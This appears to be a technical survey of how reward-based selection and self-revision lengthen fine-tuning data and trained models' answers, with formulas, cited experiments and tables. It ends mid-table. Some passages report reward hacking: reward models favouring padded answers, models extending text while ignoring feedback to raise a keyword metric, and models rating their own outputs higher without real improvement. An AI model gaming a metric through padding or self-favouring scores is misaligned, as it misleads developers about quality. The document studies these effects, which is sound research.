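The growth is slow even when the distribution is not normal. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated rounds of best-of-K selection and fine-tuning. It shows that if rewards lie in a range of width B, the best of K candidates can beat the average by at most B·√(ln K / 2). The same bound applies to length when there is a token limit, with that limit replacing B.

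The change in length is proportional to the spread σ, which developers control partly through the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more or less random. As the temperature approaches zero, all the candidates become the same answer and selection cannot change anything. Lowering the temperature can also raise the reward. In the RAFT experiments, the best of eight answers from the starting model averaged a reward of 3.41 at temperature 0.7 but only 2.48 at temperature 1.0, presumably because the more random answers were worse on average. At temperature 1.0, it took 32 candidates to reach 3.43. A developer who lowers the temperature to raise the reward will usually narrow the range of lengths too.

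### The longest answers

The average hides part of the change. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, work out exactly how best-of-n alters the mix of answers. When ties are negligible, selection multiplies an answer's probability by

n · qⁿ⁻¹

where q is the share of answers to the same prompt that score lower. With n = 8, an answer at the very top becomes eight times as common, and an answer in the middle becomes one sixteenth as common.

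When score correlates with length, keeping the top-scored answer makes very long answers more common. If lengths are normally distributed, 2.3% of answers are more than two standard deviations longer than average before selection. With the WebGPT correlation of 0.72, best-of-8 selection raises that share to 11.8%. With a correlation of 0.1, the share rises only to 3.1%.

Very long answers become more common even though lengths vary less overall. By the variance formula Pham gives, the kept answers in the WebGPT case have a standard deviation about 18% smaller than the candidates'. Their mean length, however, is higher by one candidate standard deviation, which more than makes up for the narrower spread.

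Very long examples also supply a disproportionate share of the fine-tuning tokens, so each one influences style more than a shorter example does. However, each has only one end marker, from which the model learns where to stop.

### One cut-off for all prompts

The formula also applies to rules other than best-of-n if the average z of the kept answers replaces m(n). *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) defines a broad family of selection rules, including best-of-n, in which an answer's chance of acceptance rises with its score and its rank. Under any such rule, the kept answers score above average, so they are longer on average when ρ is positive and shorter when ρ is negative.

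A cut-off applied to all prompts at once brings in a different ρ, namely the pooled correlation. Suppose a developer keeps the top eighth of all answers, whichever prompts they belong to. If scores are bell-shaped, the kept ones average 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. Using the split of the covariance from the previous section, and writing s(r) for the standard deviation of all the scores, the shift in length is

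1.65 · ( average within-prompt covariance + covariance of the prompt averages ) / s(r)

The within-prompt term is the effect already described, where the rule picks longer answers to the same prompt. The term for prompt averages is new and comes from dropping some prompts and keeping several answers to others, as in Lambert's example.

To see how much this second route can change length, suppose that length is unrelated to score within any prompt. Scores have a standard deviation of one point within prompts and one point between them. Average answer length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens across prompts and correlates at 0.3 with a prompt's average score. Best-of-8 would leave the overall average length unchanged, while the pooled cut-off would raise it by 35 tokens and, with eight candidates per prompt, eliminate more than half of the prompts.

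Best-of-n and a pooled cut-off can change length in opposite directions with the same reward model. With the Allen Institute's model, score and length had a slightly negative correlation within prompts and a positive one when pooled across prompts, though these were measured on different sets of prompts. If both patterns held in one dataset, best-of-n would shorten the answers a little and a pooled cut-off would lengthen them.

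These two kinds of shift probably affect the trained model differently, because fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer a given prompt. Over-representing prompts with long answers raises the dataset's average length even if no answer is padded, and the model can learn that some questions need more text than others. When best-of-n picks the longer answer to every prompt, the model trains on longer answers to the same questions.

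Dong and colleagues avoid the second route by ranking answers separately for each prompt, but others still use fixed cut-offs. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), which concerns images, tested a single cut-off of 0.5 on 357,300 samples and kept 57.1% of them. The cut-off fell between two clusters of scores, and training on the kept samples did not beat the starting model on several benchmarks. The recommender study likewise found that a minimum score alone helped little, and that most of the gain came from ranking candidates for the same item.

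### Repeated rounds

Many pipelines repeat the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-n M times is the same as applying best-of-nᴹ once, provided that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected answers. Two rounds of best-of-8 are then equivalent to one round of best-of-64, so the second round increases the length shift from 1.42ρσ to 2.34ρσ, which is less than double.

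Later rounds add less length because selection narrows the range of scores. The variation in length that the score doesn't predict stays the same, so the within-prompt correlation between score and length also falls. In the WebGPT case, assuming scores and lengths are normally distributed, the correlation would drop from 0.72 to 0.54 after one round.

Real models do not copy a distribution exactly, and the total depends on how they depart from it. A new model might regain the original spread and correlation, in which case every round adds the same number of tokens. Or the spread might grow with the average, since long answers have more room to differ, and then the percentage increase repeats and compounds like interest. Starting from the WebGPT estimate, the three assumptions give these total increases in average length, in tokens:

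| | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model copies the selected answers exactly | 30 | 49 | 63 |
| Spread and correlation return to their old values | 30 | 59 | 89 |
| Spread grows in proportion to average length | 30 | 68 | 117 |

Measuring ρ and σ again at each round would show which row a pipeline is following.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove more general results for a softer rule. At each round the model produces K samples, and a chooser picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward. The next model trains only on the chosen samples. The average of eʳ then rises every round by at least

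((K − 1)/K) · Var(eʳ) / e^(r\*)

where r\* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. Progress requires variance, and they prove that the variance shrinks to zero. In the end the model produces only samples with the top reward.

If the reward includes a bonus for length, length can keep drifting until the candidates no longer differ in score. The drift ends because selection can only make more common what the first model could already write. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, so it describes a tendency but doesn't predict how many rounds the drift will take. In an experiment on small photographs, with a classifier's confidence as the reward, Ferbach and colleagues found that repeated selection amplified the reward's biases. A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), shows that when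 selection runs against what users want, the users' own reward can fall over successive rounds.

Mixing in fixed reference data limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a bounded distance of the reference data, although its reward still ends up higher than at the start. Simple arithmetic shows how this works for length. Suppose selection adds d tokens per round, and selected answers make up a share c of each round's training data. The excess over the reference length settles at

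d · c / (1 − c)

With half the data selected, the total never exceeds one round's shift. With 80% selected, it climbs towards four rounds' worth.

A length limit can also stop the growth. Dong and colleagues ran their loop for roughly 10 to 18 rounds and limited answers to 128 new tokens. The starting model's answers averaged 145.4 in length, evidently in a different unit from the limit. With eight candidates per prompt, the final averages were 161.1 at temperature 0.7, 157.7 at 0.85 and 146.1 at 1.0. Average length therefore grew by between 0.5% and 11% over the whole run, far less than if the estimates above had compounded steadily. The limit is one plausible reason, but a weak correlation between length and score, or shrinking variety, would have the same effect.

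The order of those results also suggests that the one-round formula may not hold over a long run. At temperature 0.85, models trained with 16 or 32 candidates gave shorter answers than the model trained with eight, even though their rewards were higher. The lowest temperature produced the longest answers, although it should have offered the least variety.

Answer length has grown more clearly under related methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports longer answers over three rounds in which a model judged its own output, and *AIPO* (2024) found a significant length problem when repeating preference training on a model's own answers. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), when a model scored its own answers without correcting for length, the winning answer in each pair was on average 1,031 characters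 longer than the losing one. These methods also train the model away from the losing answer, so length may well change faster than when the model only imitates the top-scored answer.

### Useful length and bias

The earlier equation r = q + bL separates useful length from bias inside ρ, if content quality q can now rise with length:

ρσ = ( cov(q, L) + b·σ² ) / s(r)

where s(r) is here the standard deviation of scores within a prompt. The covariance is positive when better answers tend to be longer, and the term with b is the bias.

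*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether an ideal reward would be uncorrelated with length, partly because some prompts explicitly request a long answer.

Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of one point among the candidates and a correlation of 0.3 with length, and that the reward model adds 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length. Then the correlation between reward and length, ρ, is 0.53, and best-of-8 selection keeps answers that are on average 0.76σ longer than the average candidate. Selecting on quality alone would make them 0.43σ longer, so the bias accounts for a little under half of the shift.

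The length bias barely reduces quality, though. The kept answers are 1.38 points better than a typical candidate, compared with 1.42 points under perfect selection. A developer who checked only whether selection had improved the data would see a clear gain and could easily miss that the bias had nearly doubled the change in length.

If the bias is the same size but favours short answers, the two terms cancel and ρ is zero. Selection then does not change the average length, although selecting on quality alone would have raised it. A reward model can therefore be biased even when the correlation is zero.

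In this straight-line model, quality keeps rising with n as long as it correlates positively with the score. With real scores, the relationship can be less regular at the top. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n, average true quality either moves in only one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. It changes from rising to falling when the very highest scores go to answers that the reward model overrates. If the model overrates them because they are padded, then beyond some number of candidates, each additional one makes the kept answers longer and worse.

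## Why self-revisions add to the shift

Two independent answers to the same prompt differ in length only by chance. Choosing between them at random would leave the average length unchanged, so any shift comes from the reward model's choice. But a self-revision tends to be longer than its draft, because revising in response to criticism mostly means adding material. Even choosing at random between a draft and its revision therefore raises the average length, and a reward model that favours length raises it further.

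### Splitting the change

Let D be the revision's length minus the draft's, and let k be 1 if the selection rule keeps the revision and 0 if it keeps the draft. The kept answer is then D·k longer than the draft. If the rule keeps a share p of the revisions, the average increase is

½·mean(D) + (p − ½)·mean(D) + cov(D, k)

The first term is the increase from choosing between the original and the revision by coin toss, so it is due to rewriting. The rest is due to selection, and depends on how often revisions win overall and whether they win more often when they are unusually long. For two independent samples, mean(D) is zero, so only the covariance remains. This is the best-of-n shift from the previous section with n = 2.

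Suppose every draft has 200 tokens and every revision has 280, with equal quality. The reward model adds 0.01 points per token, and the rest of the difference between the two scores is noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The revision scores 0.8 points higher on average and is kept about 79% of the time. The kept answers average 263 tokens, compared with 240 if they were chosen at random. Of the 63 extra tokens relative to the drafts, 40 come from rewriting and 23 from selection.

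With the same reward model, choosing between two independent drafts whose lengths have a standard deviation of 40 tokens would add only 11.

The revision may also be better or worse than the draft. The table gives the average length of the kept answers, in tokens, for different quality gaps and reward models.

| Quality of the revision | Reward model favours length | Reward model ignores length | Reward model penalises length |
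|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points worse | 252 | 228 | 209 |
| Equal | 263 | 240 | 217 |
| 0.4 points better | 271 | 252 | 228 |

If the reward model favours length, a revision that is 0.4 points worse than the original is still chosen over it about 66% of the time. The kept data then averages 252 tokens, the same as when an unbiased reward model chooses among revisions that really are better, so its length doesn't show which case produced it.

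Every figure in the table is above 200. A reward model that penalises length keeps fewer revisions, but because every revision is longer than its draft, the average length can't fall below that of the drafts. When revisions score higher for any reason, such as quality, tone or layout, selecting them also adds their extra length to the dataset.

Real revisions vary in how much they add. If the increase averages 80 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, the length-favouring model keeps slightly fewer equal-quality revisions, about 75%. The average length of the kept responses still rises to 270 tokens, because the longest revisions are kept most often.

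Whether selection adds or removes tokens depends on the alternative. In the first example, it adds 23 tokens compared with a coin toss and removes 17 compared with training on every revision.

Repeated revision can also add length much faster than extra sampling. If each revision is 80 tokens longer than the text it revises and wins 79% of the time, four rounds add about 252 tokens. Taking the best of five independent drafts, which is the same number of texts, would add 23. The revision estimate assumes that the model can always add another 80 tokens and that each comparison is independent of the last.

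### Criticism that asks for more

The clearest recent measurements come from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct answered the questions in MT Bench, a set of test conversations, then criticised and rewrote its own answers. In other runs, models trained on human feedback and human edits did the criticising, the rewriting or both.

| Source of the criticism | Model that rewrites | Average length in characters | Change |
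|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | None | 2,199.8 | |
| The same model | The same model | 3,587.0 | +63% |
| Trained feedback model | The same model | 2,320.6 | +5% |
| Trained feedback model | Trained edit model | 2,614.4 | +19% |

No reward model chose between drafts and revisions here, so the increases come from rewriting alone. The same model does the rewriting in the second and third rows, and changing only the source of the criticism cuts the increase from 1,387 characters to 121. Wang and colleagues report that the model's own criticism was four to five times as long as the trained feedback model's and often encouraged more detail.

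The extra length brought little clear benefit. After self-criticism and self-revision, the model's score rose from 8.98 to 9.11 on MT Bench but slipped from 85.0 to 84.6 on Arena Hard, a harder benchmark, where the change was well within the margin of error. Some of the added text may not belong to the answer. When the model rewrote answers using the trained feedback, it sometimes began by announcing the edited response or offered several alternative versions. Unless a filter removes such text, fine-tuning will teach the next model to write it.

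Human critics also ask for additions more often than cuts. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked finance professionals to compare AI-written business briefs and suggest improvements to the one they preferred. In a pilot with 1,042 evaluations, the professionals asked for better section headers in 20%, summaries or tables in 18%, and sources in 13%. They asked for a shorter text in only 6%, although they praised clarity and brevity in the brief they had chosen in 30%.

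People can also lengthen their own writing when they revise it after feedback. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study at a machine-learning conference in which some peer reviewers received feedback from a language model. Reviews selected for feedback grew by about 14 words more than the others. Reviewers who updated their reviews after feedback added 80 words on average, compared with 2 for those who did not update. The 14-word difference is the safer estimate of the feedback's effect because reviewers chose whether to update, but it is diluted because many reviewers ignored the feedback.

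In some tasks, adding text is the easiest way to score better. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, repeated earlier experiments in which a model refines its own output. In constrained generation, where the model must write sentences containing given keywords, it often just extended its earlier sentences and ignored the feedback from the previous round, yet the measured performance kept rising. If a metric rewards included keywords and does not penalize extra words, extending the text is a safe strategy. In a code-readability task, the model likewise just made variable names longer and more descriptive.

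### Constitutional AI

The best-known early use of self-revision for training data is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to make a helpful model less harmful without human labels for harm. The researchers gave the model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer according to a written principle and rewrite it to remove the harmful content. The model did four rounds of criticism and revision per prompt, each with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

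Scores from a preference model trained to judge harmlessness rose after each revision, as did scores from one trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness. Scores from a third model, trained only on helpfulness, fell. Bai and colleagues warn that preference scores become less calibrated at higher values, so the size of a score gap is a less reliable guide to how often people would prefer the higher-scored answer. This matters most for the later revisions, which had the highest harmlessness scores. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later improvements were less obvious.

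The researchers fine-tuned a model on revisions from all four rounds, together with ordinary helpful answers, and did not use the scores to select the data. Selecting by harmlessness score would have tended to keep late revisions, while selecting by helpfulness score would have tended to keep drafts.

The paper reports scores for the revisions but not their lengths, so it doesn't show whether the answers grew. The instruction was to remove material, so the direction of any change isn't obvious. In the paper's main example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The draft recommends an app in 20 words, and the revision declines and gives reasons in 25. Removing bad advice can still lengthen an answer if the model replaces it with an explanation.

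The critiques may have mattered little for large models, though they did help smaller ones. Large models' revisions got almost the same harmlessness scores without a critique, and the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated complaints.

### Rewriting a whole dataset

Two related papers give average lengths before and after rewriting. In *Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT criticised and rewrote two public collections of instructions and responses, Alpaca and WizardLM. An older OpenAI model had written the Alpaca responses, so this was revision by a stronger model rather than self-revision. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added a step in which the student, the model about to be trained, chose between the old and new versions.

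| Average response length in tokens | Original | After rewriting | After selection by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 377.2 | 345.9 |
| WizardLM | 348.5 | 518.7 | 519.6 |

Rewriting made the Alpaca responses nearly six times as long and the WizardLM responses 49% longer. This is partly due to the prompt, which instructed ChatGPT to criticise the old answer on points including its level of detail, and to write a better one "as detailed as possible". The size of the increase is therefore weak evidence of what a neutral request to revise would do.

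ChatGPT also rewrote the instructions, which complicates the comparison. Alpaca's instructions grew from 20.7 to 37.9 tokens, and harder instructions may need longer responses. WizardLM's instructions shrank from 123.0 to 66.9 tokens while its responses grew, so longer instructions can't explain that increase.

The student did not use a reward model to choose. For instructions, it kept the version with the higher difficulty statistic, a ratio that shows how little the instruction helps it predict the response. For responses, it used the reverse ratio,

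perplexity(x given y) / perplexity(x)

where x is the instruction, y is the response, and perplexity measures how badly the student predicts a text. It kept the response with the lower ratio, which is the one that made the instruction easier to guess. The researchers then discarded every example that still had its original response, which left 37,114 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples.

The 345.9-token average therefore covers only rewritten responses. Rewriting added about 312 tokens, and the later steps removed about 31. Some of that reduction may come from the instructions, since the student rejected some of ChatGPT's longer instructions. For WizardLM, selection changed the average by less than one token. These datasets are evidence about the effect of rewriting, but they don't show how a reward model would have chosen.

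A selection rule without a reward model can still depend on length. In an example from *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, where a lower ratio is better, the two-word response "Declarative sentence." gets 0.921 because it contains little information about the question. A short program that reverses a linked list gets 0.148. A detailed rewrite of a terse but correct answer could score better than the original just by restating the topic.

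Models trained on the rewritten data wrote longer answers too. On the AlpacaEval test, the original Alpaca model's answers averaged 396 characters. A model trained on all the rewritten Alpaca data averaged 1,397, and one trained on the student's selection averaged 1,353. The newer models started from Llama 2 rather than the original LLaMA, which may explain some of the difference.

### Scoring the revisions

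If revisions are longer, their effect on the dataset depends on how often a scorer prefers them. Jiang and colleagues had models choose between their own earlier and refined outputs on five tasks. The models chose the refined version only slightly more than half the time, including 54.7% in constrained generation. In the split above, ignoring the covariance, a 54.7% win rate makes the selection part less than a tenth of the rewriting part, so choosing at random would have added almost as much length to the dataset.

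Other scorers favour revisions more strongly. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a rule that accepts a refinement only if the model itself scores it higher than the previous version. In translation into English, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rising scores over ten rounds, although an automatic comparison with human translations found no improvement. In one example, GPT-4's score for its translation of a Yoruba sentence rose from −11 to a perfect 0 over two refinements, while the human score started and ended at −11.

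That translation shrank from 15 words to 12, so its higher score was not due to added length. But in tasks where revisions are longer, the same favouritism would raise p and so make the dataset's responses longer, even if length did not affect the score.

A reward model trained on edits can learn from its comparisons to score longer answers higher. Wang and colleagues trained one to score human edits that followed feedback higher than edits that ignored it or answers left unchanged. The good edits averaged 1,749 characters and the bad ones 1,595. When they used this reward model to train their edit model with reinforcement learning, its revised answers grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters.

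They attribute the increase to the edit model no longer copying about 30% of answers unchanged. But before that, the average answer had already grown by 85 characters, or about 121 per changed answer. If the copied answers had also grown by 121 characters, the average would have risen by only 36, not 330. The edits themselves probably became longer, and a length preference learned from the comparisons is one possible reason.

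Some reward models penalise padding, including the four recent ones that Fein and colleagues tested on mathematics. With such a model, the selection part would be negative for padded revisions, as in the last column of the first table.

Revision can also make a good answer worse. Ling and colleagues had a language model refine the answers that professionals had liked best, then asked 100 new professionals to rate both versions blind. The average rating rose from 6.87 to about 7.3 out of 10. The weakest originals gained up to four points, but those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Chance exaggerates this contrast, because some originals got generous ratings by luck, which makes their revisions look worse by comparison. Some loss is still plausible, since refinement restructured strong answers needlessly and made them less specific. In those cases a reward model should prefer the draft,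 and one that favours length would be most likely to choose wrongly.

### Revisions that shorten

Revision can shorten an answer. In one refinement method, Ling and colleagues showed a language model the answer that professionals had voted best, along with the losing answers, and asked it what could be improved. This cut one rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478. The other method, which followed the professionals' written critiques, kept much of the irrelevant material, perhaps because a critique can list improvements without specifying what to delete.

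Human editors give a more systematic comparison. Wang and colleagues collected 14,461 answers that people had edited after other people wrote feedback on them.

| Type of prompt | Original length in characters | Average change after editing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1,714.6 | +34.3 |
| Science and technology | 1,609.2 | −27.6 |
| Coding | 2,243.7 | +782.0 |
| Languages other than English | 1,141.4 | −90.9 |
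| All | 1,642.7 | +170.4 |

Coding accounts for the whole average increase in length; without it, the edits shortened answers by about 28 characters on average. The researchers suggest that editors of code added comments, explanations and handling for unusual cases, which may well be useful. Individual edits varied widely, with large changes in both directions and a standard deviation of about 900 characters.

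The human edits and the model's self-revisions started from different prompts and drafts, so their lengths are not directly comparable. Still, a 63% increase looks more like a result of the model's own criticism than an unavoidable effect of revising.

### Training on selected revisions

Wang and colleagues also ran the whole sequence from drafting to fine-tuning. For each of about 22,000 prompts, Nemotron wrote eight drafts, the trained models criticised and edited them, and a scoring model picked one of the edited answers. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on the results and measured their answers on MT Bench without revising them.

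| Model | Length before, in characters | Length after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 2,199.8 | 2,508.2 | +14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1,827.6 | 2,837.5 | +55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,320.0 | 3,380.4 | +156% |

The first row is closest to self-revision because Nemotron trained on edited versions of its own drafts. The other two models were also learning to imitate a model that wrote longer answers than they did, so their larger increases are weaker evidence about revision.

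Nemotron's 14% increase is similar to the 19% that one round of trained feedback and editing had added to its answers. Rewriting could therefore explain the increase with little or no contribution from the scoring model. Testing this would require three average lengths from the training data: the drafts, all the edited answers, and the edited answers that the scoring model picked.

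## Length shifts measured in selected data and trained models

In published measurements, reward-based selection makes the answers in a dataset longer by anywhere from a few percent to double. Fewer researchers have measured how much longer a trained model's answers become. Their results suggest that fine-tuning on the selected answers passes on only part of the increase, while training on pairs of better and worse answers can lengthen a model's output far more than selection lengthened the data.

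### Selection in PiKa

The most detailed recent figures come from PiKa, a dataset of 30,000 difficult prompts. GPT-4o wrote each prompt in an assigned persona, often a specialist in a field such as medicine or engineering, and then wrote several candidate answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, chose among them.

To check whether the reward model favoured verbose answers, Yin and colleagues examined 5,000 prompts with five candidates each:

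- The chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a gap of 7.5%.
- The chosen answer was the longest of the five on 30.8% of prompts.
- The "global" correlation between length and score, apparently pooled over all prompts, was 0.31.

They conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.31, which means that length accounts for about a tenth of the variance in scores. But length can still shift the average length of a dataset without dominating any single choice.

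If length played no part, the chosen answer would be the longest of five 20% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, chance could move that figure by about one percentage point, so the observed rate of 30.8% reflects a real effect. This rate is the most useful of the three statistics because it compares answers to the same prompt. If lengths and scores are normally distributed, it corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of about 0.28.

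That is roughly twice the 0.13 that Fein and colleagues measured on general instructions for what appears to be the same reward model. The difference may not be bias, because PiKa's prompts tend to contain several requests and a longer answer may cover more of them.

The 7.5% gap overstates how much selection changed answer length in the dataset, because it compares the chosen answers with the rejected ones, not the average candidate. The size of the overstatement depends on what "rejected" means, which the analysis doesn't define. It probably means the lowest-scored answer, since PiKa's preference data pairs the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one. In that case, the average candidate's length is about halfway between the two figures. If "rejected" means all four losing answers, the average can be calculated directly from the two figures.

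| Meaning of "rejected" | Average candidate, in characters | Shift from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored answer | about 5,156 | about 187 (3.6%) |
| All four losing answers | 5,044 | 299 (5.9%) |

The shift is small partly because the candidates were similar in length. On the first reading, the selection formula implies that their lengths had a standard deviation of about 570 characters, or 11% of the average. Even always keeping the longest answer would have raised the average length by only about 13%. In the WebGPT example, the standard deviation was about 29% of the average, so the same correlation and number of candidates would have raised it by about 9%. A developer who samples from a less consistent model, or at a higher temperature, may therefore see a larger shift than PiKa's.

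Selection explains very little of the length of PiKa's answers, since even the rejected ones were nearly 5,000 characters long. The prompts average 424 characters and ask for a lot. One asks for the common causes of eye twitching, three kinds of treatment, and the rare cases that may need surgery. The two answers the paper prints in full both end with a conclusion that mostly repeats earlier points. These conclusions look like padding, but GPT-4o habitually writes them, so they probably appeared in the rejected answers too.

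### A larger shift in 2023

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed for methods that learn from human feedback, reports a much larger shift. Answers from the starting model, a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, averaged 278 characters, and the average rose to 570 when a reward model picked the best of 16 answers.

Some of this increase may come from sampling temperature rather than selection, since the researchers drew the best-of-n candidates at temperature 1.0 and used 0.7 for their other models. Still, a strong length preference in the reward model would not be surprising, because both the human and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers.

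The candidates must also have varied widely in length. By the selection formula, selecting from 16 candidates can add 292 characters only if the standard deviation is at least 165 characters, or 59% of the average length. This minimum assumes that the score depends only on length, and a more realistic correlation would require a larger standard deviation. Relative to their average length, the small model's answers therefore varied at least five times as much as GPT-4o's did in PiKa.

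A model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, gave even longer answers, with a reported average of 637 tokens. The unit is almost certainly characters, because the paper also says that outputs were limited to 300 tokens. When asked for the five most common causes of stress in the paper's example, the starting model lists them in one sentence, while the PPO model also explains each one. Some users would want the explanations, so the extra length isn't all padding.

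### From the data to the trained model

In theory, supervised fine-tuning passes the whole length shift on to the trained model. Sessa and colleagues show that fine-tuning on best-of-n answers minimises the forward KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the model's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case the model's answers have the same average length as the selected ones. This holds for prompts like those in the training data, and for a model that has learned everything it can from the data.

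Dong and colleagues report that before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B's answers to prompts from Anthropic's public comparison data had an average length of 119.9, while the answers people had preferred in that data averaged 154.2. After one pass through 112,000 preferred answers, the model averaged 145.4, closing about three quarters of the gap. The true share may be higher, because the 128-token limit applied to the model's answers but not to the training examples.

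The rewritten Alpaca data of Li and colleagues is consistent with this. Its responses were nearly six times as long as the originals, and the model trained on them gave answers about 3.5 times as long, though it also started from a better base model.

Those prompts were similar in training and testing. When they differ, the average length of a dataset can be a poor guide to the length of the model's answers. Yin and colleagues report average lengths on AlpacaEval for three versions of Llama-3-8B, presumably in characters, the benchmark's usual unit:

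| Training data | Average answer length on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| PiKa | 1,927 |
| Meta's own instruction tuning | 1,949 |
| Magpie-Pro | 2,461 |

Magpie-Pro, an earlier synthetic dataset, has much easier prompts and much shorter answers than PiKa, yet the model trained on it gives answers 28% longer than the PiKa-trained model does. The PiKa-trained model's answers are barely a third as long as its training examples. This is probably because fine-tuning ties answer length to the kind of request. PiKa's long answers respond to long, demanding requests, while Magpie-Pro includes simpler prompts, such as a request for a poem about the ocean, that are closer to much of AlpacaEval.

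This also means that PiKa's published lengths can't be used to determine how much of the selection shift reached the model. If it passed through in full and in proportion, a 3.6% shift would account for about 70 of the 1,927 characters. To measure it, one would train the same model twice on the same prompts, once on the top-scored candidates and once on candidates picked at random, and compare the lengths of the two models' answers. *PiKa* does not include this control. It includes a run in which another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the answers, but it reports only benchmark scores for that comparison, which were nearly the same.

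### When a model trains on its own answers

In PiKa, Llama learned from GPT-4o. One round of the usual rejection-sampling loop, where a model learns from its own best answers, seems to affect length less.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, drew eight answers per prompt from Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each. An answer selected this way beats a single sampled answer 8/9 of the time (89%) when the same reward model scores both, but the fine-tuned model improved only marginally on the starting model. Gui and colleagues call this fine-tuning method valid in theory but inefficient in its use of data.

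*AlpacaFarm* also fine-tuned a model on best-of-n answers, a method it calls expert iteration. Compared with a fixed baseline model, the result fell between the starting model and best-of-n selection:

| | Win rate, simulated judges | Win rate, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on best-of-n answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 selection | 45.0% | 50.7% |

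Fine-tuning kept a little over 60% of the gain from selection according to the simulated judges, and about 20% according to people. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points, so these percentages are rough. Sessa and colleagues found a similar shortfall on a summarisation task, where fine-tuning on the best of eight summaries raised reward less than two other ways of imitating best-of-n did.

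These results measure reward and preference, and length could behave differently. But there is a general reason to expect that training on selected answers will only weakly affect any property of the model's answers. If a model trained on a random sample of its own answers, the average update would be zero, because it already gives those answers the right probabilities. With selected answers, the average update comes only from the difference between the selected distribution and the original one. That difference is small for most answers, and random variation between examples can obscure it.

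A strong, simple preference can still pass from the reward model to the language model. In an early version of Dong and colleagues' experiment, the reward model mistakenly favoured emoji and the # sign. Repeated fine-tuning on top-scored samples was alone enough for the language model to collapse quickly into putting both at random places in its answers. The researchers noticed because the selected data became less diverse, and they cleaned or deleted the affected samples. A shift towards longer answers would be harder to spot this way, since a long answer can look normal.

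### Lengths after repeated selection

The same experiments give the clearest record of length after many rounds of selection and fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues started nine runs from one fine-tuned model, varying the number of candidates, the temperature and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows five of these runs and two PPO runs that optimised the same reward model.

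| Method | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 145.4 |
| Best of 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.14 | 146.1 |
| Best of 8, temperature 1.0, small penalty | 2.09 | 140.8 |
| Best of 8, temperature 1.0, large penalty | 2.03 | 142.2 |
| Best of 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.29 | 156.2 |
| Best of 32, temperature 0.85 | 2.33 | 150.0 |
| PPO, stronger penalty | 2.08 | 127.8 |
| PPO, weaker penalty | 2.16 | 125.0 |

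Average answer length changed by −3% to +11% across the nine rejection-sampling runs, with a mean change of +3.5%. Answers became shorter in two runs. Reward rose by well over a point in every run, with very little increase in length.

The PPO runs reached similar rewards with answers 12 to 14% shorter than the starting model's, so this reward model can't have required longer answers for a high score. In the comparisons used to train it, the preferred answers were only 7% longer than the rejected ones. The limit on answer length can't explain why the PPO answers became shorter.

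The experiment also trained one model on answers selected from another. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which had no prior fine-tuning, began with an average answer length of 135.1. It averaged 153.5 after training on its own top-scored answers and 161.5 after training on those of the larger LLaMA model. LLaMA averaged 150.0 at the end of its own run with the same settings. A smaller model trained on a larger model's selected answers can therefore end up giving longer answers than the larger model does. This matters for pipelines like Llama 2's, where one model supplied the data for the others.

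### Growth when training on pairs

The best-known example of length growing over rounds is *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which Llama 2 70B scored its own answers. For each new prompt the model wrote four candidates and rated each of them three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings and paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one. The next model trained on these pairs. The paper gives average lengths on AlpacaEval without naming the unit:

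| Model | Training | Average length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human-written examples and sample evaluations | 1,092 | |
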